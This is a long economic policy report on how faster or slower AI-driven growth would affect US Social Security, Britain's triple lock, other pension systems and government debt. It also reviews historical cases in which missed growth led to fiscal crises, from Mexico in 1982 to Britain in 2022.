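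The trustees also tested how much wage growth matters:

| Real wage growth, 2035 to 2100 | Cost | Income | Shortfall | Combined funds run out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53% a year | 19.4% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 2034 |
| 1.14% a year (central assumption) | 18.1% | 13.7% | 4.4% | 2034 |
| 1.74% a year | 16.8% | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2035 |

*Cost, income and shortfall are averages over 75 years, as percentages of the earnings that Social Security taxes.*

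Faster wage growth closes about a quarter of the long-run gap and moves the exhaustion date by a year at most. The Social Security Administration explains that higher wages raise payroll tax revenue immediately but raise benefits only gradually, as new people retire. But a fund with less than seven years left has little time to gain from this delay.

These growth rates describe the years after 2035, so they are a poor test of a boom that starts sooner, but a rough calculation for that case gives a similar answer. If taxable wages grew one percentage point a year faster from 2027, the retirement fund would collect about $300 billion more by the end of 2032. The fund is on course to lose its last $2.3 trillion over seven years, an average of more than $330 billion a year, with the largest losses at the end, so the boom would postpone exhaustion by less than a year.

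In the late case, if AI took half as long as computers to raise productivity, growth would pick up around 2035, three years after the retirement fund ran out. The trustees also ran 5,000 simulations in which birth rates, wages, inflation and other factors varied as they have in the past. In 95% of them, the combined funds ran out between 2032 and 2039.

Growth matters more over 75 years. Each extra 0.1 percentage point of annual real wage growth reduces the shortfall by about 0.19% of taxable earnings. In the mildest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, GDP grows roughly half a percentage point faster each year, which would close about a fifth of the shortfall if wages kept pace. To close all of it through growth, real wages would have to rise about 3.5% a year for 75 years, three times the central assumption.

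Social Security's central projection already relies on AI or something like it to raise productivity growth. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) assumes that productivity across the whole economy will grow by 1.63% a year in the long run. It grew by 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019, and CBO projected in 2025 that it would grow by 1.32% a year in the two decades after 2035. The programme's actuaries expect any boost from AI to help lift growth from its recent pace to the assumed rate. If productivity instead kept growing at 1.20% and wages followed, the 75-year shortfall would be about 5.2% of taxable earnings rather than 4.4%. Even 4.4% is the largest shortfall in nearly half a century, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

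The exhaustion date is more a legal deadline than a financial one, because the Treasury already borrows from the public whenever the fund cashes in a bond. Boccia (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that Social Security's cash deficits have added more than $1.5 trillion to the national debt since 2010 and will add another $3.4 trillion by 2032. CBO assumes in its debt projection that the government keeps paying full benefits after that. Congress could do this by borrowing openly, and a forecast of faster growth from AI would be a convenient argument for it.

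### Growth that bypasses taxable wages

Congress last overhauled Social Security in 1983, when the retirement fund was empty and had to borrow from the disability fund to pay pensions. The reform raised the retirement age and the payroll tax. Its designers expected it to last 75 years, but it will have lasted just under 50. *1983 v. 2032*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, looks at which forecasts went wrong.

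Average real wages rose by 28% by 2000, slightly more than the 24% projected in 1983. But earnings grew by 62% for the 6% of workers above the payroll tax cap, and by only 17% for everyone else. The share of all wages subject to the payroll tax has fallen from 90% in 1983 to 82.5% now. At the old share, the tax would have raised another $112 billion in 2025, or 9% more.

The Roosevelt Institute blames the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis as well as inequality, and restoring the 90% share would not close the gap. Still, the episode shows that a pension scheme can run short even when the growth forecast is right.

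AI could have the same effect if it mainly raised the pay of people who already earn more than the cap. New pensions follow the average of all wages, including pay above the cap, so large rises at the top would increase everyone's future pension without increasing the taxable part of those salaries. The trustees estimate that another fall of 7.5 points in the taxed share would add about 1% of taxable earnings to the shortfall, similar to the effect of losing half a point of wage growth.

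If the gains went to profits instead, the payroll tax would collect nothing from them. New pensions would not grow either, because wages would not grow. The scheme's finances would therefore look much as they do today, even though the economy had become far richer.

Job losses would be worse than slower growth because they raise the number of pensioners per worker. In the example with 2% growth, if a tenth of workers lose their jobs for good, the cost of pensions rises from 16.5% of wages to 18.3% of the remaining wages, slightly more than it would if growth fell by a full point. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, model displacement on that scale, but ITIF thinks displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently.

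The government could pay for pensions with other taxes, but the link to payroll tax was a political choice that has lasted. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* quotes President Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 explanation that with those taxes in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Workers feel they have bought their benefits. But the link also makes the programme depend on wages, which might become a smaller part of the economy.

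### If people live longer

If AI improves medicine, people could live longer, and pension schemes would have to support them for longer. If people in the example retired at the same age but drew a pension for 22 years instead of 20, there would be 55 pensioners for every 100 workers instead of 50. At 2% growth, the cost would rise from 16.5% to 17.8% of wages, which would cancel about four-fifths of the saving from an extra percentage point of growth.

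The US trustees assume that death rates will fall by 0.73% a year. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of annual decline adds 0.15% of taxable earnings to the shortfall, because most of the lives saved are of people past working age. In a 2024 simulation by Harris and colleagues, AI made death rates fall by 2% a year. Extending the trustees' estimate that far adds about 1.9% of taxable earnings to the shortfall, as much as an extra percentage point of wage growth would remove. The trustees never tested such a large change, so the figure is only a guide.

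Raising the pension age limits the cost of state pensions. Britain's pension age is due to reach 68 in the late 2030s and 69 in the 2070s, and the OBR estimates that each one-year rise saves about 0.3% of GDP. If 65-year-olds could expect to live another 29 years by the 2070s, instead of 26, state pension spending would be higher by 0.7% of GDP. Raising the pension age by a further two or three years would offset that increase.

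### Britain's triple lock

Since 2012, Britain has raised its state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. Under this *triple lock*, pensions grow faster than both prices and wages if inflation is higher in some years and wage growth in others. Suppose prices rise by 4% and wages by 1% in one year, and the next year the figures are reversed. After two years, prices and wages are both about 5% higher, but pensions are more than 8% higher, and the formula does not later remove the extra 3%.

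The OBR projects that state pension spending will rise from 5% of GDP to about 9% in 2075-76 under the triple lock. If the pension rose only with earnings, spending would reach about 7%, with ageing accounting for the whole increase. If it rose only with prices, spending would be 5.4% of GDP lower than under the triple lock, which would put it below today's level. Few people would accept price indexation of a flat-rate pension, because new retirees would also start on an amount that had fallen far behind wages.

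Official forecasters underestimated the cost of the UK state pension's triple lock. By 2029-30 it will add £15.5 billion a year compared with earnings indexation, about three times what the original assumptions implied. Inflation was more volatile and wage growth weaker than expected, and earnings growth did not determine the increase in eight of the first 13 years.

Slow growth makes the triple lock more expensive even if inflation is steady. In the OBR's low-productivity scenario, productivity grows by only about 0.2% a year. With inflation at 2%, earnings would rise by roughly 2.2%, less than the 2.5% minimum increase in pensions. Pensions would therefore grow 0.3 percentage points faster than wages each year, and would rise by about 14% relative to wages over 45 years. If AI instead pushed wage growth well above 2.5%, pensions would rise with wages, so their cost would not fall relative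 to wages. British taxpayers therefore carry the risk of slow growth without the saving that fast growth brings to US Social Security.

The triple lock may end in its present form after the next election. *Burnham to scrap pension triple lock after next election* (Jones, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the change in September 2026, with the savings going to social care. Full Fact is tracking a pledge to pass the necessary law in this Parliament (*Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?*, 2026). The Labour politician Torsten Bell defended the change by arguing that a pension cannot grow faster than wages forever (*The Future of the Triple Lock*, 2026). The current formula continues until the election, and by 2029-30 it will have raised the full pension to a record share of earnings, somewhat over 30%.

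The OBR made its projection before the announcement. If the new formula tracks earnings over time, pension spending in the 2070s should be nearer 7% of GDP than 9%. If governments spent the savings on social care, debt would fall by less than the lower pension spending suggests.

### Automatic cuts in Sweden and Japan

Sweden and Japan tried to take the decision away from politicians. Since a reform in the 1990s, each Swedish worker has had an account in the main pay-as-you-go scheme. The account holds no invested money, but its balance grows with average incomes. At retirement, the scheme converts the balance into a pension based on life expectancy. The pension then rises each year by the growth of average incomes minus 1.6 percentage points, so it keeps up with prices only if real incomes grow by at least 1.6%. In the earlier example, pensions under this rule cost 17.1% of wages at any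 growth rate.

Sweden also has an automatic brake. If the scheme's promises exceed its assets, pensions and accounts grow more slowly until assets again cover promises. Most of those assets are the estimated value of future contributions. The brake first took effect after the financial crisis. Pensions fell in cash terms by 3.0% in 2010, 4.3% in 2011 and 2.7% in 2014.

Swedish politicians softened the cuts. Before the first one, parliament changed the formula to average the value of the scheme's reserve funds over three years, which made the cut smaller and spread it out. With an election due in 2010, the government also reduced income tax for pensioners, which moved part of the cost from the pension scheme to the general budget. But the cuts went ahead, and the parties behind the original reform kept the brake.

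Japan's rule was weaker. In 2004 the government capped contributions to the employees' scheme at 18.3% of pay and let pensions adjust instead. The rule would cut each year's pension increase by the percentage decline in the number of contributors, plus 0.3 percentage points for longer lives. But it could not reduce pensions in cash terms. Prices and wages were flat or falling for most of the following decade, so there was rarely an increase to cut, and the rule first took effect in 2015.

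By then, the standard pension for a couple had risen to about 63% of average take-home pay, although the reform was meant to lower it gradually from 59%. In 2016 parliament let the government carry missed reductions forward to years with higher inflation, and the rule applied in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Because older pensioners escaped the early cuts, younger ones face cuts for longer.

The ban on cash cuts made Japan's reform acceptable to voters, but it also disabled the rule during the stagnation that made the rule necessary. Sweden's rule could survive disappointing growth from AI with much less harm to the public finances, as long as the government did not fully compensate pensioners.

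### Pensions that depend on share prices

Funded pensions pay out of invested savings, so AI affects them through markets as well as wages. Many workplace schemes follow share indexes, which weight companies by market value. When AI companies' shares rise faster than others, savers end up with more of their money in those companies without choosing to.

In a *defined contribution* scheme, the saver bears the risk. Two-thirds of British private-sector employees were in such a scheme or a personal pension in 2021, up from 22% in 2012. A saver with £100,000, 80% of it in shares, would have £72,000 left after the 35% fall in share prices that the OBR modelled. A 30-year-old can wait for a recovery and buy cheaper shares in the meantime, but someone about to retire may have to live on less. The government bears some of the loss because poorer pensioners claim more means-tested benefits and pay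 less towards their own social care. Curry (2026, *PPI*) expects private pensions to play a bigger role once the triple lock changes, which would leave more of people's retirement income exposed to markets.

In a *defined benefit* scheme, the employer promises a set pension and must make up any shortfall. Few British private employers still offer one, but public employers do. Britain's local government scheme had assets and liabilities of around £550 billion each in 2024-25, and US states and cities run similar funds.

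These funds have to assume a future rate of return, and US public schemes typically assume around 7% a year. To pay $100 in 20 years, a scheme expecting 7% has to set aside $26 today. If it earns only 5%, that $26 grows to $69, and either taxpayers cover the other $31 or workers accept less. A crash would cause a shortfall faster. If shares fell by 35%, a fully funded scheme with 60% of its money in shares would lose 21% of its assets. To recover over 20 years, it would need extra contributions of about 2% of its liabilities every year, even if its investments earned 7% from then on.

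In 1999, during the internet boom, California's legislature raised public employees' pensions after CalPERS, the state's main pension fund, advised that investment gains would cover the cost. Share prices began to fall the following year, and the state's contributions later rose steeply. A fall in technology shares now would again reduce the state's tax revenue from capital gains and increase its pension bill at the same time.

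Social Security's trust fund holds only Treasury bonds, so a stock market crash would not affect it directly. But the fund also would not benefit if AI moved a large share of national income from wages to profits. Funded pensions would pass some of those profits on to retired workers, though how much would depend on the price they had paid for their shares. Investors who buy after prices have risen to reflect an AI boom can earn poor returns even if the boom arrives.

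## When has missing growth turned into a fiscal crisis?

Many economies have grown more slowly than their governments planned, but few of those governments then had a *fiscal crisis*, in which lenders refuse to refinance the debt at a rate the government can afford. The government must then default, accept a rescue or change its budget within weeks. Slow growth raises debt over years or decades, so most crises also had a more sudden cause.

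### How a slowdown turns into debt

In *Growth Implosions and Debt Explosions* (2001), the economist William Easterly compared developing countries' growth from 1960 to 1975 with their growth from 1975 to 1994, when growth slowed in much of the world. He found that debt ratios tended to rise where growth had fallen. He then recalculated each country's debt as if growth had continued at its earlier rate. By this calculation, Costa Rica, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon and Togo would have had stable or falling debt ratios and no debt crises.

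Easterly (2013), in *The Role of Growth Slowdowns and Forecast Errors in Public Debt Crises*, extends the analysis to rich countries and sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a government's primary balance is just enough to hold its debt ratio steady. If growth then falls and nothing else changes:

yearly rise in the debt ratio ≈ fall in the growth rate × debt ratio

With debt at 50% of GDP, a fall in growth from 4% to 2% causes an unwelcome but gradual rise in the debt ratio, of about one percentage point a year, to 61% after ten years.

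Debt rises much faster if the government has planned its spending around the old growth rate. Suppose that revenue and non-interest spending both start at 20% of GDP and the interest rate stays at 4%. Revenue now grows by 2% a year with the economy, but spending keeps rising by 4%. After ten years the primary deficit is 4.3% of GDP and debt has reached 85%. Easterly mainly criticizes the governments in the study for not adjusting their budgets to the new growth rate. Many budgeted as if the old rate would continue, which Easterly considers an unreasonable expectation.

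The 2001 results probably overstate how much of the debt came from slow growth. Part of the slowdown between 1975 and 1994 resulted from the debt crises, which caused deep recessions. Easterly looks only at the effect of growth on debt, and notes that an effect of debt on growth would strengthen the correlation. The 2013 calculations apply an accounting identity to past data, which shows how much a slowdown added to debt but not why the government let the debt rise.

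Creditors were slow to learn from the experience. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the World Bank and the IMF designed debt relief for the poorest borrowers, and their staff had to show that debt would not climb again. Campaigners opposed spending cuts, so the projections had to rely on growth instead. The growth forecasts for these countries overshot by about one percentage point a year more than those for other developing countries. Easterly concludes that staff raised the forecasts to make the debt look sustainable.

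### Does high debt slow growth?

If high debt slows growth, a country that misses its growth target could enter a spiral of rising debt and weakening growth. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted 20 advanced economies by their debt ratios from 1946 to 2009. They reported average growth of 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and minus 0.1% when it was above 90%. Paul Ryan, a leading Republican in Congress, and George Osborne, then Britain's chancellor, cited their work while arguing for lower deficits.

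Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and found, in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, that average growth at debt above 90% of GDP should have been 2.2%. A coding error had left several countries out of the calculation. Reinhart and Rogoff had also omitted the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debt above 90% and their economies grew in most years. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9% in the other.

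The third problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth over its years above 90%, then gave every country equal weight, regardless of how many such years it had. New Zealand's single remaining year, a deep recession, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years of moderate growth.

The correction removed the sudden collapse in growth at 90%, but growth above that level was still about one percentage point lower than in the group just below it. Panizza and Presbitero point out in *Is high public debt harmful for economic growth* that slow growth may have caused the high debt. A recession reduces tax revenue and GDP, and both effects raise the debt ratio.

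To separate the effect of debt on growth from the effect of growth on debt, Panizza and Presbitero (2014), in *Public debt and economic growth*, used changes in debt that came from exchange rates rather than growth. When a country's currency falls, its foreign-currency debt rises relative to GDP even if economic growth is unchanged. In their sample of OECD countries, the link between debt and growth disappeared once they corrected for reverse causation.

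Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, and the correction assumes that exchange rates do not affect growth in other ways, although the result held up in checks. The post-war data include very few rich countries with debt near 300% of GDP, so they cannot be used to test the OBR's estimate that debt of that size would make Britain substantially poorer. But the data make a tipping point at 90% unlikely. The United States and Britain are both near or a little above that ratio now, and this evidence does not suggest that their growth is about to collapse because of it.

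### The American surpluses of 2001

The closest precedent for a budget that relied on a technology boom is the US federal budget in 2001. By January of that year the government had run surpluses for three years, and CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* projected that they would continue, totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. Productivity had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1996, up from about 1.5% in the previous two decades, and CBO assumed trend growth of 2.7% a year from then on. It expected GDP to grow by about 3% a year.

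In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Anderson 2001), CBO's deputy director told the Senate that by 2006 the surpluses would be large enough to pay off all the debt then available for redemption, and that there was only a small probability of a deficit that year if policy did not change.

The government ran deficits totalling $6.2 trillion instead. In May 2011, CBO (2011) divided the $11.8 trillion difference by cause:

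| Cause | Effect on the budget, 2002 to 2011 |
| --- | --- |
| Tax laws | −$2.8 trillion |
| Discretionary spending, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | −$2.9 trillion |
| Laws changing benefits and other mandatory spending | −$1.4 trillion |
| Interest on the borrowing caused by these laws | −$1.4 trillion |
| Economic conditions and other errors in the forecast | −$3.3 trillion |
| Total | −$11.8 trillion |

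New laws account for 72% of the swing. Even if the forecast had been perfect, the government would have run deficits totalling $2.9 trillion with those laws in place. Without them, it would have run surpluses totalling $2.3 trillion despite the forecast errors.

CBO calls the table a very rough approximation, and it probably makes the laws look somewhat more expensive than they were. It includes the 2008 bank rescue at its first estimated cost of $189 billion, an estimate CBO later lowered to $19 billion. CBO's baseline also assumed that discretionary spending would rise only with inflation, so spending that merely kept pace with the economy appears as an increase by Congress. And some of the laws were a response to the recession, including the bank rescue and the stimulus laws of 2008 and 2009, which together account for about $850 billion.

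Labonte (2007), in *The Federal Budget*, separated weak growth from other forecasting errors for 2001 to 2007, which CBO did not do. Economic conditions explained only about 7% of the budget's deterioration. After the 2001 recession, the economy grew almost exactly as predicted, by 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2007 instead of 3.1%.

About a quarter of the deterioration came from technical errors, mostly tax revenue that was lower than the state of the economy implied. During the boom, capital gains and rising top incomes had helped to lift personal income tax from 11.5% of taxable personal income in 1994 to 14.5% in 2000, and CBO expected it to reach 15.5% by 2011. Much of the extra revenue disappeared when share prices fell. Britain's current forecasts depend on the same kind of revenue. US growth did not fall far short of the forecast until the financial crisis, and more than half of the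 $3.3 trillion in forecast errors came in 2009–2011.

CBO had warned that so few years of faster productivity growth were weak evidence of a new trend. In its pessimistic scenario, productivity growth returned to 1.5%, income tax fell back as a share of income and health costs rose faster. This reduced the ten-year surplus to $1.6 trillion, closer than the main projection to the $2.3 trillion that would have remained without new laws. Congress acted before it was clear which projection was right. Within a year, according to CBO (2002), the projected surplus had dropped from $5.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and about 60% of the decline came from legislation, chiefly the tax cuts of June 2001 and extra discretionary spending.

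US federal debt rose from about a third of GDP in 2001 to about two-thirds in 2011 without a fiscal crisis. The government's ten-year borrowing rate fell from around 5% in early 2001 to under 3% for much of 2011. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's took away the country's top credit rating in August 2011, investors bought more Treasury bonds and yields fell further. But the missing surpluses left the United States with less room to borrow later, and it is short of that room now.

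### Latin America in 1982

In the 1970s, Latin American governments had good reason to expect growth. Their economies had been growing by more than 5% a year, and Mexico, which had discovered large oil fields, grew by more than 8% a year from 1978 to 1981. The Mexican government planned for the economy to keep growing about as fast in the following years. Foreign banks had plenty of oil exporters' money to lend, and the region's foreign debt doubled between 1978 and early 1982, to more than $300 billion.

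Most of this debt was in dollars, and about two-thirds of it had a floating interest rate that followed short-term rates in London or New York. When the US Federal Reserve raised rates to bring down American inflation, interest costs rose on old loans as well as new ones. The benchmark rate on dollar loans rose from around 6% in 1977 to above 16% in 1981, an increase of about six percentage points after subtracting US inflation. Prices for oil and other exports then fell, and investors moved their money out of the region.

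The debt equation gives a rough idea of how much each shock mattered. Take a country with foreign debt of 50% of GDP, all in dollars and at floating rates:

| Shock | Effect on the debt ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Growth falls from 6% to zero | About 3 points a year |
| The real interest rate rises by six points | About 3 points a year |
| The currency loses 30% of its real value against the dollar | 21 points at once |

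*Illustrative calculation. Each row changes one thing and leaves the others as they were.*

Slow growth and high interest rates do about equal harm to public finances, and a fall in the currency does much more harm than a year of either. The Mexican peso lost more than 30% of its real value during 1982. The central bank couldn't help, because it could print pesos but the banks wanted dollars.

In August 1982 Mexico told the US government and the IMF that it could no longer repay its loans as they fell due. Banks stopped lending to the rest of Latin America, and most of the region's governments had to renegotiate their debts over the next year or so. Average income per person in the region was lower in 1990 than in 1980. Many countries got lasting relief only from 1989, when the US Treasury's Brady Plan let them exchange old loans for bonds with a lower face value or interest rate.

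The order of events suggests that slow growth did not start the Mexican crisis. The economy was still growing by more than 8% in 1981, when interest rates were already near their peak. Output fell in 1982 and 1983, partly because the government had run out of dollars. The expectation of fast growth had contributed to the crisis earlier by making heavy borrowing look safe to the government and its lenders. Missing growth is a more plausible original cause in countries that had slowed down in the 1970s, such as Costa Rica.

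### Portugal, Italy and Greece

Countries that joined the euro in 1999 or soon after gave up their own currencies and could borrow almost as cheaply as Germany. Their growth had already slowed. Easterly finds that between the periods 1960 to 1985 and 1986 to 2010, average annual growth fell from 4.4% to 2.7% in Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain, and from 3.5% to about 2.5% in the other seven early members.

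Between 1999 and 2010, the budget ministries of the five countries overestimated growth by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year:

| Country | Average overestimate of growth, 1999 to 2010 | Debt in 2007 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portugal | 1.7 points | about 70% of GDP | Rescue loans in 2011, repaid in full or on course |
| Italy | 1.7 points | about 104% | Borrowing costs above 7% in 2011, no rescue loan |
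| Ireland | 1.4 points | about 24% | Rescue loans in 2010 after a banking collapse |
| Greece | 1.1 points | about 103% | Rescue loans from 2010, default in 2012 |
| Spain | 0.4 points | about 36% | European loan for its banks in 2012 |

Neither column of figures predicts the outcomes well. Greece missed its forecasts by less than Italy and had about the same debt, but only Greece defaulted. Spain and Ireland had very little public debt before the crisis. Their property booms had raised tax revenue for years, and when the booms ended, their governments lost that revenue and had to support failing banks.

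Most of the missing growth also came during the crisis. Without 2008 to 2010, the average overestimate was only 0.3 points. Easterly objects to leaving those years out, because a recession within twelve years is not unusual and forecasters should allow for one. But the full-period figures include the crisis itself, so they cannot show that a decade of disappointing growth caused it.

Portugal is the clearest case of slow growth leading to a fiscal crisis. Its economy grew by only about 1% a year in the 2000s, and its debt was rising well before lenders lost confidence. Italy had slowed down earlier, in the 1990s. Because its debt was already above 100% of GDP, each percentage point of lost growth added more than a point a year to the debt ratio. Italian governments limited the increase by running primary surpluses in most years.

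Greece's economy grew by around 4% a year from 2000 to 2007. Borrowing funded much of that growth, but the government treated the boom as permanent. As early as 2001, the European Commission called the Greek growth forecast "ambitious, at the upper level of possibilities." In October 2009 a new government announced that the deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and the final figure for that year was about 15% of GDP. Lenders now had reason to doubt all the official numbers, and within months Greece needed rescue loans from other European governments and the IMF. In 2012 it defaulted on roughly €200 billion of bonds, and their owners lost more than half the face value. Spending cuts and tax rises deepened the recession, and the economy eventually shrank by about a quarter.

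None of these countries could create euros to buy back its own bonds, and early in the crisis the European Central Bank (ECB) bought them only reluctantly. A lender who feared that others would refuse to refinance Italy had good reason to refuse too. In late 2011, Spain had less debt relative to GDP than Britain, but it paid around 6% to borrow for ten years while Britain paid little more than 2%. Spain's property market had collapsed, but such a large gap is hard to explain without the fact that Britain had its own central bank.

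In July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced a programme to buy the bonds of countries that accepted conditions on their budgets. Italian and Spanish borrowing costs fell steeply, although the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme. Slow growth had helped to cause the crisis, but central-bank support ended it while Italy's economy was still shrinking and its debt ratio was still rising.

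### Japan since 1990

Japan lost more growth than any of these countries, and for longer, but never defaulted. The economy grew by more than 4% a year in the 1980s. Then share and property prices collapsed, and growth has averaged around 1% or less since. Prices also stagnated, so GDP in money terms was smaller in 2012 than in 1997. Tax revenue stagnated with it, while the population aged and governments spent heavily to support the economy. Gross public debt rose from about 65% of GDP in 1990 to well over 200%.

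Japan's interest rates fell along with its growth. Ten-year yields were around 7% in 1990, under 2% for most of the period after 1997, and close to zero by 2016, so for a long time the government's debt grew without increasing its interest bill. But r minus g was positive for much of the 1990s and 2000s, because growth in money terms was close to zero. This pushed up debt relative to GDP, yet lenders kept refinancing it.

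The Japanese government's lenders were mostly Japanese. Companies that had borrowed heavily in the 1980s spent the next two decades paying off their loans, and households kept their savings in banks and insurers, which bought government bonds. The country as a whole lends more abroad than it borrows. From 2013 the Bank of Japan also bought government bonds, until it owned about half of them. The government owns large financial assets as well, so its net debt is considerably smaller than its gross debt.

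The lost growth still harmed Japan in other ways. The government raised its consumption tax in stages from 3% to 10%. Savers earned almost no interest for a generation, and workers' real wages hardly rose. As inflation returned after 2021, the Bank of Japan began to raise interest rates and buy fewer bonds, and the ten-year yield passed 2% in December 2025. Each year the government now has to replace maturing bonds that pay almost no interest with new ones at higher rates.

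Japan's experience offers other governments only limited reassurance. Disappointing growth pushed interest rates down there because the private sector wanted to save far more than it invested. The United States and Britain both rely on foreign savings, and the AI boom is adding to the demand for capital. If the boom ended and companies started paying off debts, as Japanese companies did after 1990, American interest rates might well fall too. They probably would not fall if growth disappointed while investment and deficits stayed high.

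### Britain's "Growth Plan" of 2022

Britain's crisis came before anyone could know whether the economy would grow faster. On September 23, 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, published *The Growth Plan*. It set a target of 2.5% growth a year, well above what official forecasters expected, and announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The government had also promised to subsidise energy bills that winter, at a cost nobody could estimate with confidence. It published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) alongside the plan.

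Even if the plan had worked, the extra tax revenue would have come late. If the government collected 40% of any extra GDP in tax and spent none of that revenue on anything else, GDP would have had to be about £110 billion, or roughly 4%, higher to pay for the tax cuts. Reaching that level would have taken four years with an extra percentage point of growth every year, starting immediately.

Investors immediately sold British government bonds. The pound fell to a record low of less than $1.04, and the 30-year yield rose by more than a percentage point within a few days, to about 5%. The increase barely affected the government's payments on its existing debt, because British bonds have an average maturity of around 14 years, among the longest of any large borrower.

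Rising yields were a more urgent problem for the owners of those long bonds. A rise from 4% to 5% cuts the price of a 30-year bond by about 15%, compared with 8% for a ten-year bond. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their holdings of long bonds, and as prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds raised cash by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy long bonds for 13 working days. It bought about £19 billion of them and later sold them.

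Truss dismissed Kwarteng on October 14. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts, and on October 20 Truss announced her resignation. Yields fell back to roughly where they had been before the plan.

The episode does not show that investors will always reject a government that borrows against future growth. Interest rates were rising worldwide in 2022, the Bank of England had announced its own bond sales the day before the plan, and forced selling by pension funds caused a large part of the fall in bond prices. Nor did investors object when the US government spent its projected surpluses in 2001. But the US had low debt, falling interest rates and a supportive official forecast, none of which Britain had in 2022. A government that cut taxes today in expectation of AI-driven growth, against the advice of its own forecasters, would be in much the same position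 as Britain.

### Which features turned a shortfall into a crisis?

| Case | Currency of the debt | Maturity | Main lenders | Central-bank support | r minus g beforehand | Political room to adjust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico, 1982 | Mostly dollars | Short, largely at floating rates | Foreign banks | None in dollars | Negative, then sharply positive | Little, as oil revenue was falling |
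| Greece, 2010 | Euros | About 8 years | Mostly foreign | Reluctant | Negative until the recession | Very little, with a deficit of 15% of GDP |
| Portugal, 2011 | Euros | About 6 years | Mostly foreign | Reluctant | Slightly positive | Little, under a minority government |
| Italy, 2011 | Euros | About 7 years | Domestic and foreign | Reluctant until 2012 | Positive | Some, with a primary surplus but a weak coalition |
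| United States, 2001 to 2011 | Dollars | About 5 years | Domestic investors and foreign central banks | Strong | Close to zero | Ample but unused |
| Japan since 1990 | Yen | Medium, later about 9 years | Almost all domestic | Strong | Mostly positive until about 2013 | Considerable, used slowly |
| Britain, 2022 | Pounds, about a quarter linked to inflation | About 14 years | Pension funds, the Bank of England and foreign investors | Brief but effective | Negative | Ample, used within weeks |

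*Maturities and descriptions are approximate.*

The clearest difference between the cases is whether a country could count on a central bank to buy its debt. Mexico and the euro members could not, and each had to seek a rescue or nearly did. The United States, Japan and Britain could, and none missed a payment. Italy is the most useful case because it moved from the first group to the second in 2012 without any improvement in its growth or its debt.

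Seven cases are not many, though, and having its own currency does not guarantee that a country will avoid default. Russia defaulted on rouble debt in 1998, when it could have printed the money. A central bank can calm investors by buying bonds during a panic, as the Bank of England did, but if it keeps buying because the government cannot afford to pay, it will eventually cause inflation, and lenders will lose money without a default. Japan avoided this because its prices were flat or falling for most of the period.

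r minus g is a poor guide. It was negative in Greece and Britain shortly before their crises and positive in Japan for two decades without one, which agrees with Mauro and Zhou's finding that the gap gives no warning of default. Maturity made less difference than one might expect too. Short debt was dangerous for Mexico, whose interest costs rose almost immediately, but the United States refinanced its short debt without trouble. Britain's long bonds protected the Treasury and nearly ruined some of their owners.

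Domestic lenders helped Japan, but they are not always more patient than foreign ones. In Britain, domestic pension funds did much of the forced selling. Bad information may matter as much as who holds the debt. Greek governments had published false deficit figures and Truss's government published no independent forecast, so investors in both cases had to guess how bad the position was.

Missing growth was rarely enough to cause a crisis. It made governments more vulnerable by raising their debt and leaving them less able to respond. Whether a crisis followed depended mostly on whether they had borrowed in a currency their own central bank could supply and whether lenders trusted them to change course.

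### Which of today's borrowers are vulnerable?

The United States has the strongest protection against a fiscal crisis. It borrows in dollars, the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds, and its taxes are low by the standards of rich countries, so it has room to raise them. But it has to refinance about 30% of its debt within a year, and foreign investors hold a similar share. If AI-driven growth failed to appear, a sudden refusal to lend would be much less likely than years of rising interest costs, perhaps with higher inflation, until Congress acted. Congress could also cause a default by failing to raise the legal limit on federal debt.

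Britain also borrows in its own currency, and at longer maturities, but investors have shown they will react quickly to its budgets. About a quarter of the debt is linked to inflation, so the government cannot inflate that part away. Pension funds, once the most dependable buyers of long bonds, are buying fewer of them. But in 2022 the government reversed its policy in less than a month. A crisis caused by disappointing growth would probably force Britain into an early and unpopular budget rather than a default.

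Japan has the largest debt and still has most of the features that protected it. Domestic investors and the central bank hold nearly all of the bonds, and higher interest rates will take years to apply to all of the debt. But Japan now has inflation, and if it persists, the Bank of Japan can no longer buy unlimited amounts of bonds without making it worse.

Euro members are better protected than they were in 2010, but less so than countries with their own currencies. The ECB created another bond-buying programme in 2022, but it can refuse to buy the bonds of a country that breaks the EU's budget rules. Italy has very high debt and slow growth, and would probably gain less from AI than Britain or the United States. France has had trouble agreeing on any budget, and two of its governments fell over their budget plans between December 2024 and September 2025. Greece is now safer than its debt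 ratio suggests, because it owes most of its debt to European rescue funds and other governments, which gave it decades to repay.

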